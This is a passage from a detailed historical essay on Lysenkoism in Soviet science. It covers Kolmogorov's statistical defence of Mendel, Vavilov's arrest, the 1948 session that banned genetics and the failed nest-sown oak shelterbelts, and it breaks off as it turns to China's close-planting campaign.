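In 1939, the year before Vavilov's arrest, N. I. Ermolaeva repeated some of Mendel's pea crosses and announced that his ratio of three dominant offspring to one recessive was wrong. The ratio varied a lot between her plant families. One had 18 dominant offspring and 13 recessive, and another had 12 and 1.

Families should vary, though, because each seed is a separate draw. A family of 20 will have 15 dominants on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × ¾ × ¼), or about 1.9, so a family with 13 or 17 is not unusual. If Mendel was right, chance alone should put about 32% of families more than one standard deviation from the predicted ratio. Serebrovsky showed the article to Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of modern probability theory, who counted the families that far from the ratio, which Ermolaeva had treated as evidence against Mendel. They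 made up 33% of the total for flower colour and 31% for seed-leaf colour. Kolmogorov then compared the whole spread of results with the expected bell curve, found a good fit, and in 1940 called her data "a new brilliant confirmation of Mendel's laws".

Stark and Seneta reworked the numbers in *A.N. Kolmogorov's defence of Mendelism* and found that this claim was too strong. Many families were too small for Kolmogorov's test, and some of the records look like mistakes. One supposed hybrid produced 50 dominant offspring and no recessive ones, which should happen less than once in a million families of that size. They left that family out, along with all families of fewer than 20 seeds. Chance alone would produce a spread as wide as the remaining one about one time in ten. Ermolaeva's data are therefore compatible with Mendel's ratio, but they support it less strongly than Kolmogorov claimed.

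Lysenko published a reply, along with one by Ernst Kolman, a Party mathematician who had led attacks on his own field. Kolman objected that data that fit a theory don't prove it, because they may fit other theories too. This is true, but Ermolaeva had claimed that her data ruled out Mendel's theory, and Kolmogorov needed only to show that they did not. Lysenko had already complained in October 1939 that Mendelism rested on statistical regularities rather than biological ones. Anyone who accepted that argument could also dismiss Konstantinov's vernalization figures, which were statistical too.

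Kolmogorov did not depend on VASKhNIL for his job. A breeder who did the same kind of sum on wheat yields usually did.

### Vavilov's arrest and the end of his institute

In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko had written to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, to complain that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. They said that he and other geneticists were trying to "give the impression of science being persecuted in our country". They thus treated complaints of persecution as evidence against the geneticists, and the same accusation applied to much of what Vavilov would tell the October conference.

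The police arrested Vavilov on 6 August 1940. On 9 July 1941 a military court sentenced him to death for sabotage, espionage and belonging to an anti-Soviet organization, according to the Iofe Center's *Vavilov Nikolay Ivanovich*. The authorities commuted the sentence to 20 years' imprisonment on 23 June 1942. He died in prison in Saratov in January 1943, aged 55, after what The New York Review of Books describes as prolonged malnutrition.

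Lysenko took over the Institute of Genetics, but he does not seem to have done so by persuading its staff. Saito, in *The Institute of Genetics from 1939 to 1940*, describes resistance to him in and around the institute and finds that its geneticists still had more influence than his school around April 1940. If so, Vavilov's arrest four months later gave Lysenko the control he had not managed to win inside the institute.

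Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov who had sided with Lysenko, took over the Leningrad plant institute and dismissed virtually all of Vavilov's followers. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, at least 10 of the institute's leading researchers were shot or died in prison after Vavilov's arrest, 12 more spent many years in prison or exile before their release, and more than 26 lost their jobs. The historians call the list far from complete.

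In Nazi Germany, by one count, the state arrested and murdered two biologists and dismissed 39 for political or racial reasons. That is 41 in the whole country, compared with at least 48 from a single Soviet institute. This comparison covers only what happened to working biologists, not the two regimes' killing in general.

The dead included Georgii Karpechenko, who had turned a sterile radish-cabbage hybrid into a fertile plant through chromosome doubling, and Grigory Levitsky, a specialist in chromosome structure. Seeds can survive in storage for years without such specialists, but it is much harder to replace people who know where each sample came from and how it performed in earlier trials, or who can use a microscope to show an official that a supposed new species is ordinary wheat.

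### How much of this was Lysenko's doing

Vavilov's death has the clearest link to the genetics dispute. Lysenko had publicly accused him and Karpechenko of hampering his methods, and the letter to Molotov followed. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that the letter prompted Vavilov's arrest, though the 14 months between the two leave some room for doubt. Most of the losses at the plant institute are probably also linked to the dispute, since these people had worked with Vavilov and the dismissals removed his followers as a group.

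The shootings of 1937 are harder to attribute to the genetics dispute. Muralov died soon after Lysenko complained about his academy, but this was the height of Stalin's general terror, and the state had already shot Muralov's brother Nikolai, a former ally of Trotsky, that February. The police might well have arrested him even if Lysenko had not complained. Tulaikov, one of the four specialists who had asked for trials of vernalization in 1929, died in custody in early 1938, after the press had attacked his advice on farming dry land, a dispute about agronomy that had little to do with genetics. Borinskaya and colleagues say that many geneticists and agronomists were shot in these years and that the exact numbers are unavailable, so nobody can give a reliable total for deaths caused by the genetics dispute alone.

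Kolchinsky (2014), in *Nikolai Vavilov in the years of Stalin's 'Revolution from Above' (1929-1932)*, argues from archival evidence that Vavilov's fate was sealed between 1929 and 1932, before Lysenko was a major force in Soviet science. The Party documents that Kolchinsky and Shalimov published in *«Шестой континент» Н. И. Вавилова* ("Vavilov's 'Sixth Continent'") suggest how this happened. By 1932 he could no longer choose his own staff and had lost much of his control over his institutes. His accusers had already charged him with following the wrong research strategy, neglecting practice, holding theories alien to Marxism and clinging to bourgeois science.

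Kolchinsky is also one of Borinskaya's co-authors, and the two accounts are reasonably compatible. The Party had turned against Vavilov early, and Lysenko's accusations probably affected when the police acted and who took over the institutes. Lysenko could not order an arrest, but he signed the letter even though by 1939 he had seen what happened to people whom others denounced.

The division of blame matters a great deal for judging Lysenko but less for assessing the damage to wheat breeding, because a station that lost its best statistician lost the same expertise whether the police arrested him for supporting Mendelian genetics or because of his brother.

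### What a scientist could still write

Despite the purge, universities and schools continued to teach genetics, laboratories continued to study it, and biologists criticized Lysenko in public until 1948. Siegelbaum's *Lysenkoism in Biology* also notes that genetic research survived Vavilov's arrest. But a geneticist who attacked Lysenko's theory in a university lecture was in a different position from an agronomist who got a bad result from a method that farms were ordered to use.

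If a breeding station in 1941 had sown winter wheat "trained" to stand frost, and frost had killed most of it, the agronomist could report that training did not work. But that report would go to an academy whose president had invented the theory and had blamed earlier failures on enemies. The agronomist could more safely describe the result without lying outright or telling the ministry to stop. One option was to write that the farm had carried out the method badly, though this might put a farm chairman in prison. The agronomist could also write that the variety was unsuitable and the work should continue, list the yields without a conclusion, or describe only the plot behind the barn that had survived.

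A rough calculation shows how easily such caution makes reports worthless. A useless method might pass a trial by luck one time in five. If stations admit nine out of ten failures and report the rest as successes, about 28% of their reports on the method will be favourable. If they admit only one failure in ten, 92% will be. The chance that ten stations all praise the method is about three in a million in the first case and 43% in the second. An official who receives ten favourable letters without knowing how frightened the stations are will take them for overwhelming evidence.

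Good breeding results also became misleading. Pavel Luk'ianenko, another former student of Vavilov, used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust. In 1948 he said publicly that his work was based on Michurinist agrobiology. It is hard to blame him, since this kept a useful breeder at work and his wheat in the fields. But anyone in Moscow who judged theories of heredity by their harvests would have counted his wheat as a success for Lysenko.

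## The August 1948 session that banned genetics

After the war, Soviet biologists resumed their open attacks on Lysenko, and for a time they seemed to be winning. Borinskaya and colleagues describe many letters to the Party's Central Committee, some from plant breeders, complaining that Lysenko could not bear criticism and used officials against his opponents. In July 1945 the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai Vavilov's younger brother, became president of the Academy of Sciences, and many scientists hoped that his appointment meant an end to the persecution. But Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko* ("Stalin and Lysenko"), writes that Stalin chose him to look as if he had had nothing to do with the elder brother's arrest.

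In November 1947 and February 1948, leaders of several branches of biology criticized Lysenko at Moscow State University conferences. His new claim that plants of the same species do not compete with each other had brought non-geneticists into the dispute, including a plant physiologist and a specialist in animal geography.

On 27 October 1947, Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for protection and for administrative measures against geneticists in research and teaching. He argued that genetics served eugenics and racism and had nothing to offer farming. Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's position was the only scientific one and promised the Party's support.

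### A lecture and a resignation

Yuri Zhdanov, a 29-year-old chemist, ran the Central Committee's science department. His father, Andrei, ranked second to Stalin in the Party, and Yuri married Stalin's daughter. On 10 April 1948 he criticized Lysenko in a lecture to regional Party officials, adding that he was giving only his own opinion. Lysenko got the text through Mark Mitin, the philosopher who had assessed the 1939 conference, and could see that local officials would treat the lecture as an instruction despite the disclaimer. A week later he complained to Stalin, and after a month without an answer he sent the minister of agriculture his resignation as president of VASKhNIL. The minister had no authority to accept it, so the question went to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee.

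Medvedev quotes two accounts of what Stalin said there in late May. Dmitrii Shepilov, the propaganda official who had approved the lecture, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin wanted to support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists". (Lysenko's side called geneticists Morganists or Weismannists, after Thomas Hunt Morgan and August Weismann.) Stalin is milder in a minister's diary entry for 31 May. He says that the Party has no room for personal opinions, and that Lysenko has made mistakes and needs watching, but that nobody should destroy him as a scientist. The diary is probably better evidence of Stalin's tone, and it suggests that he backed Lysenko while knowing that some of Lysenko's work was bad.

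Andrei Zhdanov tried to limit the damage by preparing a Party resolution on biology, with a report by Shepilov and Mitin. Stalin decided instead to have Lysenko give the report at a meeting of scientists. Stalin edited the draft, cutting its claim that all science depends on class, and went through his changes with Lysenko on the night of 27 July. According to Medvedev, he also told Lysenko to announce that the Central Committee had read and approved the report, although it had not.

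Borinskaya and colleagues doubt the widespread belief that the geneticists came close to winning. The chronology supports their doubt, since Stalin had promised Lysenko support more than five months before Yuri Zhdanov's lecture. The Cold War had cast suspicion on supporters of Western science. Another famine had killed about two million people after the Second World War, and the government needed someone to blame and a promise of better harvests.

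### 200 grams of branching wheat

The promise was branching wheat, whose ears have side branches and carry far more grains than ordinary ears. Stalin had received some from Georgia in 1946, and that December he called Lysenko to the Kremlin and gave him seed to work with. Borinskaya and colleagues put the gift at 200 grams, enough to sow about 17 square metres at an ordinary rate. Medvedev describes a sack, followed by more sacks from Georgia.

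Growers had known this wheat since ancient Egypt but had good reasons for mostly growing something else. It needed rich soil and wide spacing, and it put too much of its growth into leaves. When sown as densely as ordinary wheat, it was prone to disease and low in protein. Its flour had too little gluten to make bread. Lysenko knew earlier attempts to bring it into farming had failed, but he said he could solve the problem in two or three years by "retraining" the plant.

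Borinskaya and colleagues report that Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms per hectare. Medvedev gives 10,000 for the 1948 harvest, with 100,000 hectares under the crop by 1951. Even the lower figure was more than twelve times the usual yield of 700 to 800 kilograms, and five times the wheat yield in an exceptionally good year.

By the autumn of 1947, the wheat had yielded 500 kilograms per hectare at Odessa, half the regional average. Frost had destroyed all of it near Omsk, and plots on Lysenko's own station outside Moscow had yielded between 400 and 3,000 kilograms. Lysenko reported these figures in the October letter, so in this case Stalin, the one person who could have stopped the project, knew about the poor results. Stalin replied that Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, and suggested trying near Kiev or in western Ukraine. This was quite sensible advice for a southern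 plant, but it blamed the failures on the locations rather than the wheat, when even the best plot had yielded only a fifth of 15,000 kilograms.

The agronomist Ivan Iakushkin praised branching wheat at the August session, according to the verbatim record, *О положении в биологической науке* (1948) ("On the Situation in Biological Science"). He admitted that nurseries had sown it for many years, always with poor results and very poor grain. But he said that an ordinary ear held 1 to 1.2 grams of grain, while a branching ear could hold 3 grams on a cautious estimate and perhaps 4 or 5. Because the plants stood further apart, he said, there would be 1.5 million ears instead of 5 million.

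He did not multiply these numbers out. If he meant ears per hectare, ordinary wheat would yield 5,000 to 6,000 kilograms and branching wheat only 4,500 on his cautious estimate. With 5 grams in every ear, branching wheat would yield 7,500 kilograms, half of the 15,000 Lysenko had promised, which would require 10 grams per ear. Real fields of ordinary wheat yielded far less than 5,000 kilograms, because most lacked good soil, enough rain or a full stand of plants.

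### Eight speakers out of 56

The session opened in Moscow on 31 July 1948 with about 700 people present, including biologists, agronomists, livestock specialists and economists. The government had just appointed 35 new full members to the academy. Lysenko's report filled the first sitting. The next day the participants went to his station to look at branching wheat. In the discussion that followed, 56 people spoke, eight of whom defended genetics.

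Many geneticists were absent, and one of Lysenko's followers, A. A. Avakian, proposed that by staying away they had put themselves outside Soviet science. He also wanted the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii, who had not yet spoken, to be made to state his views so that members would know whether to help or hinder him. Zavadovskii spoke and said that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists.

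Joseph Rapoport, a geneticist, talked about using chemicals to produce mutations, which could save breeders years of searching for useful variants. He said that biologists were close to understanding what genes were made of, and that Lysenko was the one at odds with Darwin, since inheritance of acquired traits does not fit the theory of selection. Ivan Schmalhausen, an evolutionary biologist whom Lysenko had named as a leading enemy, made the same point more fully, describing how environment, mutation and natural selection work together. Lysenko's side still kept alleging that geneticists ignored the environment.

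The botanist Petr Zhukovskii was more conciliatory. He invited Lysenko to write a textbook and offered to accept his method if it worked in practice. But he doubted that grafting could pass on heredity without a transfer of chromosomes, and suspected that stray pollen explained Lysenko's supposed graft hybrids.

Lysenko answered him on the last day by displaying tomatoes. *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), the English translation of his closing remarks, describes grafting a variety with yellowish fruit and deeply cut leaves onto one with red fruit and leaves like a potato's. Most seed from the potato-leaved plant grew true to type, but six seedlings had cut leaves, and several of those bore yellow fruit. He argued that stray pollen could not be responsible, because everyone knew that such a cross gives red fruit in the first generation.

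This was a better argument than most Lysenko made that week, though it relied on Mendel's own findings about recessive traits. He also didn't mention that a few seeds might have been misplaced, which would explain a seedling with cut leaves and yellow fruit, since it looks just like the variety he had grafted on top. Any of the six with red fruit would look like an ordinary cross. He mentioned no ungrafted plants grown alongside for comparison.

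Vasilii Nemchinov, a statistician who directed the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, met the most hostility. He said he was not a biologist. When he remarked that scientists could see and stain the mechanism of heredity, someone called out that it was only dyes and statistics. Someone else told him to resign. He replied that he was not trying to hold on to his job, but that it would be wrong to shut down the work of Anton Zhebrak, a geneticist on his staff who was breeding wheats with extra sets of chromosomes. He said students should learn both Lysenko's theory of plant stages and the chromosome theory. He also defended Petr Konstantinov, a critic of vernalization whose varieties grew on millions of hectares.

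Lysenko got a laugh by saying that a statistician would naturally find the chromosome theory easy to grasp. The theory rested entirely on chance, he said, and "science is the enemy of chance". He had made much the same complaint about Mendelism in 1939, but this time supporters filled the hall, and they applauded loudly.

### The announcement and the recantations

Some participants had kept hoping the Party would leave the science to scientists. On 7 August Lysenko began his closing remarks by saying that someone had sent up a note asking what the Central Committee thought of his report. He replied that it "has examined my report and approved it", and everyone stood and clapped.

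Zhukovskii, the geneticist Sos Alikhanian and the biologist I. M. Poliakov retracted their speeches at the same sitting. That morning *Pravda* had printed a repentant letter from Yuri Zhdanov, but Zhukovskii and Alikhanian both insisted that they had decided the evening before to recant, and not because of the letter. Each named the session's chairman, a deputy minister, as a witness. Alikhanian promised to remake his students and colleagues as well as himself. Zhukovskii said he was not acting out of cowardice, and said while recanting that he still believed plants of the same species compete with each other.

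Medvedev was a student of Zhukovskii's and met him in Crimea a week or so later. When they were alone, Zhukovskii told him he had made a "Brest-Litovsk peace" with Lysenko, a reference to the 1918 treaty in which Lenin's government gave up huge territories to Germany to survive. The other defenders of genetics later recanted, except Rapoport. The Party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

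### Orders and dismissals

The session ended with a unanimous resolution calling for an overhaul of biological research and teaching. An academy of agriculture could not enforce this in universities, but the Party and the ministries could, and they acted quickly. On 9 August the Central Committee's secretariat intervened in the main colleges of biology and agronomy. Vsevolod Stoletov, who had spoken after Nemchinov and attacked him, got Nemchinov's job. Prezent became head of biology at Moscow State University and took over the department of Darwinism in Leningrad.

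On 23 August Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists" and had failed to educate students in the new doctrine. The order thus applied to what teachers had said before the ban. University heads had to remove genetics from courses and research.

*Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), the Academy of Sciences' resolution of 26 August, extended the campaign to the academy's own institutes. It removed senior biologists, closed laboratories and ordered new research plans and editorial boards. Sergei Vavilov endorsed Lysenko's ideas in public but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In return for his endorsement, the authorities let him carry out the purge himself, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities.

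Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed a commission on the history of Soviet genetics, wrote that institutions dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, in the autumn of 1948 alone. He wrote that several thousand people in total lost their jobs, rank or leading positions. The figure of 127 looks incomplete, since more than 50 people lost their posts in the Siberian town of Tomsk. Zhebrak and Konstantinov both had to leave the Timiryazev academy, where Lysenko took over the department of genetics and breeding. At least three biologists killed themselves, including Dmitrii Sabinin, one of the plant physiologists who had criticized Lysenko in 1947.

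Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including Schmalhausen's on Darwinism, along with mutant strains and other genetic material. Geneticists kept many mutations in living stocks of fruit flies, which they had to breed every few weeks, and nobody could recreate a lost stock from written notes. The destruction was over by the time Medvedev returned to Moscow in early October.

Siegelbaum counts the session as one of five times in Stalin's last years when the Party intervened to settle a scientific dispute. The outcome was less clear-cut in the other four disputes, including those over linguistics and physiology.

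### New labels for old wheat

A breeder could keep working if he described his work in approved terms, as Luk'ianenko did with his rust-resistant wheat. Iohann Eichfeld, who had taken over Vavilov's plant institute, told the session that the institute had released more than 170 new varieties during and after the war and would reach 200 in 1949. He cited this as proof that Michurinist theory was useful in studying the world collection of crops. But breeding is slow, so many of the 170 must have begun as crosses or selections made while Vavilov was still director. Borinskaya and colleagues say that Eichfeld understood perfectly well what genetics did for breeding.

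Relabelling of this kind did farms little direct harm. The varieties existed, and if the yield trials were honest, an official could still find out which wheat to sow. But he no longer had a way to learn how to develop the next variety.

Suppose that over a decade, 18 institutes breed by crossing and selection and release two good varieties each, while two institutes try to train plants and release none. If all 20 reported their methods honestly, the ministry could easily choose between them. If all 20 call their work Michurinist, the ministry sees 36 successes for Michurinist methods and nothing to compare them with. It might then tell ten of the 18 to actually start training plants. Output would eventually fall from 36 varieties a decade to 16, but crosses made before the order would keep producing new varieties for several years, so the ministry would at first have good reason to think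 the order had done no harm.

When someone in the hall asked Nemchinov which varieties his academy had bred by Michurin's method, and for the trial results, he named a gooseberry.

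## Shelterbelts sown in nests: the denial of competition within a species

On 20 October 1948, the Soviet government and the Party approved a plan to protect the southern steppe from drought with belts of trees. Lysenko sat on the scientific committee that advised the new forestry directorate. He wanted the trees sown in nests, with dozens of acorns to a square metre, because he believed plants of the same species do not compete with each other. Biologists outside genetics had openly attacked this belief in November 1947, but doing so was much riskier after the August 1948 session.

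### What Lysenko claimed

Darwin had argued that the struggle for existence is usually fiercest within a species, because its members live in the same places, need the same food and face the same dangers. Lysenko attacked this idea in a lecture to plant breeders in November 1945. He claimed that overpopulation in nature "was not, is not and cannot be", except by chance, on small plots and for a short time. He also argued that rivals within a species would only weaken each other, so their struggle could not drive evolution forward. Vinarski (2024), in *«Новое учение о виде» Трофима Лысенко* ("Trofim Lysenko's 'New Doctrine of the Species'"), considers the denial of competition within a species one of the few more or less original parts of Lysenko's biology.

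Lysenko gave a simpler version of the argument to the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta* in October 1947. Wolves eat hares, he said, but hares do not eat hares, and wheat does not crowd out wheat. The comparison ignores competition for food, since two hares that never touch each other still compete if there is only enough grass for one.

The argument was also political. Darwin had drawn on Thomas Malthus, who taught that populations tend to outgrow their food, and whom Marx and Engels despised. In *Soviet Biology* (1950), the English text of his August 1948 report, Lysenko quoted Engels's complaint that Darwin had carried bourgeois economics over into nature. Vinarski notes that no Soviet biologist could defend Malthus, and that even Lysenko's opponents took care to disown him; foresters who observed that oaks shade each other therefore had to explain why this was not Malthusianism.

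Lysenko applied the idea to trees most fully in a 1949 paper that Hungarian foresters translated as *Kísérletek erdősávok telepítésére fészkes eljárással* ("Experiments in Planting Forest Belts by the Nest Method"). He compared the members of a species to the organs of one body and argued that all their interactions serve the species' survival and growth in numbers. He concluded that struggle and mutual aid exist only between species. He wrote that seedlings in thick young growth keep competitors off the ground without hindering each other. As the trees grow, he claimed, fewer are needed to close the canopy, so the surplus ones die.

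He added, correctly, that a dense stand separates into upper, middle and lower layers, and that the trees in the lowest layer weaken and die. This is a fair description of competition for light, though he refused to call it that. He also had no good explanation of how seedlings could evolve to give way to their neighbours. A seedling that gives way leaves no seed, so an inherited tendency to do so should disappear. It could persist if the neighbours were close relatives that carried the same tendency, but biologists worked that argument out in terms of genes, mainly in the 1960s.

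Lysenko exempted crops from self-thinning. He wrote that when wheat is sown far too thickly, no plant can develop normally, and that in dry districts the whole field may die without producing grain. This is hard to explain if wheat plants do not compete with each other. Despite this exemption, Chinese officials later applied his denial of competition to grain.

### How a crowded stand thins itself

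Russian foresters have discussed how densely to plant trees since the 1750s, and Usoltsev and Malenko (2014), in *Лесные культуры разной начальной густоты* ("Forest Plantations of Different Initial Density"), still call it one of the least settled questions in forestry. Although the best spacing depends on the species, the site and the kind of timber wanted, foresters knew that crowded trees grow thinner trunks.

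Newly sprouted seedlings are too small to affect each other, but as they grow, their leaves and roots meet. By then some are slightly taller, because they came from bigger seeds or sprouted a few days earlier. A taller plant shades a shorter one much more than the shorter one shades it, so the small lead grows. Eventually the shaded plant makes less sugar than it burns to stay alive, and it dies, often after a drought or disease that a stronger plant would have survived. Its neighbours spread into the gap until they touch again, and the process repeats.

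The botanist Vladimir Sukachev, who became Lysenko's main opponent on this question, had tested the effect of crowding on dandelions in the 1920s. Georgii Gause described the experiment in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). Sukachev grew three inherited types of dandelion in separate plots at two spacings. With the plants 18 centimetres apart, between a tenth and a third of them died, depending on the type. At 3 centimetres, between half and three quarters died. Each plot held only one type of dandelion, so competition from other species could not explain the difference.

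In 1963 the Japanese ecologist Kyoji Yoda and his colleagues described a regularity in how crowded stands thin. If N is the number of living plants per unit of ground and w is their average mass, then

w = k × N^(−3/2)

where k is a constant for the species. The rule has a simple geometric justification. Suppose plants keep the same shape as they grow. The ground a plant covers increases with the square of its height, and its mass increases with the cube, so mass is proportional to covered ground to the power 3/2. Once the plants cover all the ground, each has an area of 1/N, which gives the formula.

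A hectare with 10,000 saplings averaging 1 kilogram holds 10 tonnes of trees. Once three quarters of them have died, the rule predicts that the remaining 2,500 will average 8 kilograms and total 20 tonnes. Lysenko was therefore right that a thicket can lose most of its seedlings and still become a good wood.

Ecologists later disagreed about the exponent. Donald Weller reanalysed the evidence in 1987 and found that the exponent varied too much between stands to support a single law. In 1998 Brian Enquist, James Brown and Geoffrey West argued for −4/3, reasoning that a plant's use of resources rises with its mass to the power 3/4. If a hectare supplies a fixed amount of resources, N × w^(3/4) stays constant, so w is proportional to N^(−4/3). The 2,500 survivors would then average about 6.3 kilograms instead of 8. Both derivations assume that plants share limited space or supplies, so neither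 supports Lysenko's denial of competition within a species.

Growing oaks at several densities in weeded soil and measuring the survivors could test Lysenko's claim that oaks do not compete with each other. If he was right, the survivors should be the same size at every density. Counting dead seedlings in a nest could not test the claim, because both Lysenko and his critics expected most of them to die.

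### The plan and the instructions

Planting trees on the steppe was sensible because a belt of trees slows the wind over the field beside it, so the soil dries more slowly and snow stays to melt into the ground. The United States had planted belts across the Great Plains in the 1930s after the Dust Bowl, and Russian foresters had been planting on the steppe for about a century and had grown some fine oak woods there.

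The size of the Soviet plan was new. The historian Paul Josephson describes 70,000 kilometres of belts, 30 to 100 metres wide, and 45,000 reservoirs and ponds. At those widths, the belts would cover between 210,000 and 700,000 hectares. The whole decree called for planting about 5.7 million hectares, roughly the area of Croatia, by 1965, mostly on collective farms.

Lysenko told workers to hoe a small hollow for each nest, throw in some earth from an old oak wood and set seven or eight acorns on it, 5 to 7 centimetres deep. They then dug four more hollows around it, each 30 centimetres from the centre, and planted them the same way, which put 35 to 40 acorns on about a square metre. The earth was meant to supply mycorrhizal fungi, which live on tree roots and help them take up water and nutrients, and this part of the advice was reasonable.

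Lysenko expected one or two oaks to remain in each nest after 30 to 50 years, with about 1,000 trunks per hectare. This implies 500 to 1,000 oak nests and up to 40,000 acorns per hectare, at least 94% of which would fail or die by design. Maples, in separate nests, and rows of Siberian pea shrub followed a year after the oaks.

Farms also had to sow annual crops such as rye between the nests in the early years, to shade the seedlings and keep out couch grass, which Lysenko called one of the forest's worst enemies. They harvested the last rye when the oaks were four years old, after which he thought the belt would need no more sowing. But rye and oak are different species, so by his own theory they should compete. Lysenko answered that annual crops have no special organs for fighting tree roots. The crops would still take water, which young oaks on dry steppe could least spare, but he claimed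 that good cultivation would more than make up for this.

Lysenko's case for nests drew on a real failure. In the late 19th century, state foresters had to plant the steppe in a so-called normal pattern, with single oaks 60 centimetres from elms, ashes or maples. The elms began to overtop the oaks after three or four years. Foresters cut back the elms' branches, then their tops, then whole trees, but most of the oaks still died. By the twelfth to fifteenth year, the plantings were collapsing. Lysenko blamed the theory that oaks compete with oaks, which he thought had led foresters to separate them and surround them with more harmful species.

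Lysenko was probably right about the elms, because a slow-growing oak does badly next to a fast-growing elm. The forester Ogievsky had also had good results earlier with dense patches of oak, sowing about 200 acorns on two square metres to hold off aspen. These cases show that an oak can suffer more from an elm than from another oak. Lysenko concluded that oaks do not harm each other at all, which neither case tested.

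In the 1949 paper, Lysenko admitted that nobody had tried the whole system anywhere, and he proposed a trial. Research institutes and forestry stations would sow several thousand hectares starting that spring, 70% in nests and 30% by the usual local method for comparison. This was a much better design than the vernalization questionnaires, although he also told the institutes to keep strictly to his theory while they tested it. It takes years to learn whether an oak belt will survive, but officials extended nest sowing well beyond the trials from 1949.

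### Dead seedlings and the Botanical Journal

Sukachev, who led the Academy of Sciences' expedition on shelterbelts, recorded that by September 1951 all the trees sown in nests in the Ural territories had died.

The deaths do not by themselves show that crowding killed the trees. The English oak's natural range ends around the Urals, so oaks sown there had to cope with a hard climate as well as with the rye and each other. Poorly stored acorns would also have failed in any arrangement. Separating these causes required ordinary plantings on the same sites, like the 30% strips in Lysenko's proposal. The deaths do refute his belief that a thick enough nest would protect the species on the ground it occupied, because no oaks survived there.

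*Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young, 1978) repeats an estimate, reported by the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, that cluster planting wasted one billion roubles. If these are roubles of the time, when an average state employee earned about 640 a month, the sum would have paid some 130,000 people for a year. The estimate is a round number, best read as an order of magnitude. It also covers only the nests. The shelterbelt plan as a whole did some good, since some collective farms with surviving belts harvested more grain because their soil held more water. The government dropped most of the plan after Stalin died in 1953.

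Late in 1952, Sukachev, who edited the *Botanical Journal*, printed the first public attack on Lysenko's biology since the August session, written by Nikolai Turbin, who had spoken in support of Lysenko in 1948. Turbin criticized Lysenko's claims about the origin of species, which were much stranger than the denial of competition that had led to them. In *New Developments in the Science of Biological Species* (1950), Lysenko had written that Darwinists were "forced to invent" competition within species to explain the gaps between species. He rejected their explanation and proposed instead that a species produces a new one by a sudden leap.

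Lysenko's evidence came mostly from cereals. He reported that durum wheat sown late in autumn had turned into bread wheat within two or three generations, going from 28 chromosomes to 42. In 1949 his colleagues had found more than 200 grains of rye in ears of wheat, and he argued that neither birds nor people could have put them there. Many of the ears came from districts where rye commonly grew among the wheat, and people had searched the ears specifically for stray grains. Vinarski writes that such examples soon turned out to rest on misread observations or fabrication. According to Turbin, Lysenko also told a meeting in February 1953 that warblers give birth to cuckoos.

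The article appeared, surprisingly, while Stalin was alive. Historians cited by Vinarski say that Stalin approved it himself because he had grown jealous of Lysenko's claim to be the final judge in biology. Vinarski suspects that Turbin's phrase "new doctrine of the species" was a deliberate hint, since Stalin had recently discredited the linguist Nikolai Marr's "new doctrine of language". In 1953 Lysenko wrote to the journal to protest that it was discussing a doctrine that did not exist.

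Sukachev published his own long paper on relations within and between plant species that year. The argument continued in the journals until 1955, when hundreds of scientists signed a letter to the Party against Lysenko. The dandelion results had been in print since the 1920s, but if Vinarski's sources are right, scientists became able to use the evidence from the dead shelterbelts largely because Stalin had changed his mind about Lysenko.

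### When neighbours help

Nests have two real advantages. The first is the number of acorns. If each acorn has a 5% chance of becoming an established tree, a spot with 35 acorns has a chance of 1 − 0.95^35, or about 83%, of producing at least one. This requires no mutual help, but it assumes that the acorns live or die independently. A drought that dries out the whole square metre kills all 35, so the extra acorns add very little protection against it.

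The second advantage is shelter. Mark Bertness and Ragan Callaway proposed in 1994 that plants help each other more where conditions are harsh, and later field studies have often supported this. A clump of seedlings shades the soil, breaks the wind and leaves less room for grass. Suppose this saves one seedling 30 units of water in a hot summer, while its neighbours' small roots take 20. The seedling is then 10 units better off than it would be alone. Three years later, the neighbours' roots may take 60 units while their shade still saves only 30, leaving the seedling 30 units worse off.

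Plants tend to gain more from their neighbours than they lose to competition while they are small and the main danger is heat, wind, weeds or bad soil. The benefit lasts longer when the neighbours have different needs, so many of the best examples involve a shrub sheltering a seedling of another species. On very dry ground even the early benefit is doubtful, and ecologists disagree about how often neighbours there take up more water than their shade saves.

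Plants of the same species can help each other. Brian Silliman and his colleagues reported in 2015 that planting marsh grass in clumps, instead of spacing it out as restoration projects usually did, roughly doubled its growth on average. The plants lacked oxygen because they stood in waterlogged mud, and clumped roots can share the oxygen that leaks from them. A forester who knew this could reasonably try nests on weedy ground with enough rain.

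Lysenko promised good shelterbelts for the least possible labour because trees sown in nests would thin themselves, so foresters would not have to decide when to start removing them. Some nests survived. At the Stone Steppe, an old centre of shelterbelt research south of Voronezh, foresters laid out 23.6 hectares of nest-sown woodland between 1948 and 1954. *Methods of Formation of Sustainable and Highly Productive Forest Plantations* reports that these belts have to be thinned in a noticeably different way from ordinary ones. In *The Influence of Different Methods of Creating Forest Shelter Belts*, Rybalkina, Tunyakin and colleagues compared belts established by different methods and found that oak belts can be productive and last a long time if foresters keep tending the oaks.

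## Close planting and deep ploughing in China, 1958–1960

Lysenko denied that members of the same species compete with each other. Chinese officials applied this idea to grain, although he had exempted crops from it. From 1958 they told farms to plant rice and wheat several times more densely than usual (close planting) and to turn the soil far below the usual depth (deep ploughing). Both policies were part of an eight-point farming programme whose other points were mostly sensible.

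The orders were part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to take China straight into full communism. The Party merged farms into communes of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 people and expected hard work and revolutionary spirit to make up for the lack of machines and fertilizer.

### The eight-point programme

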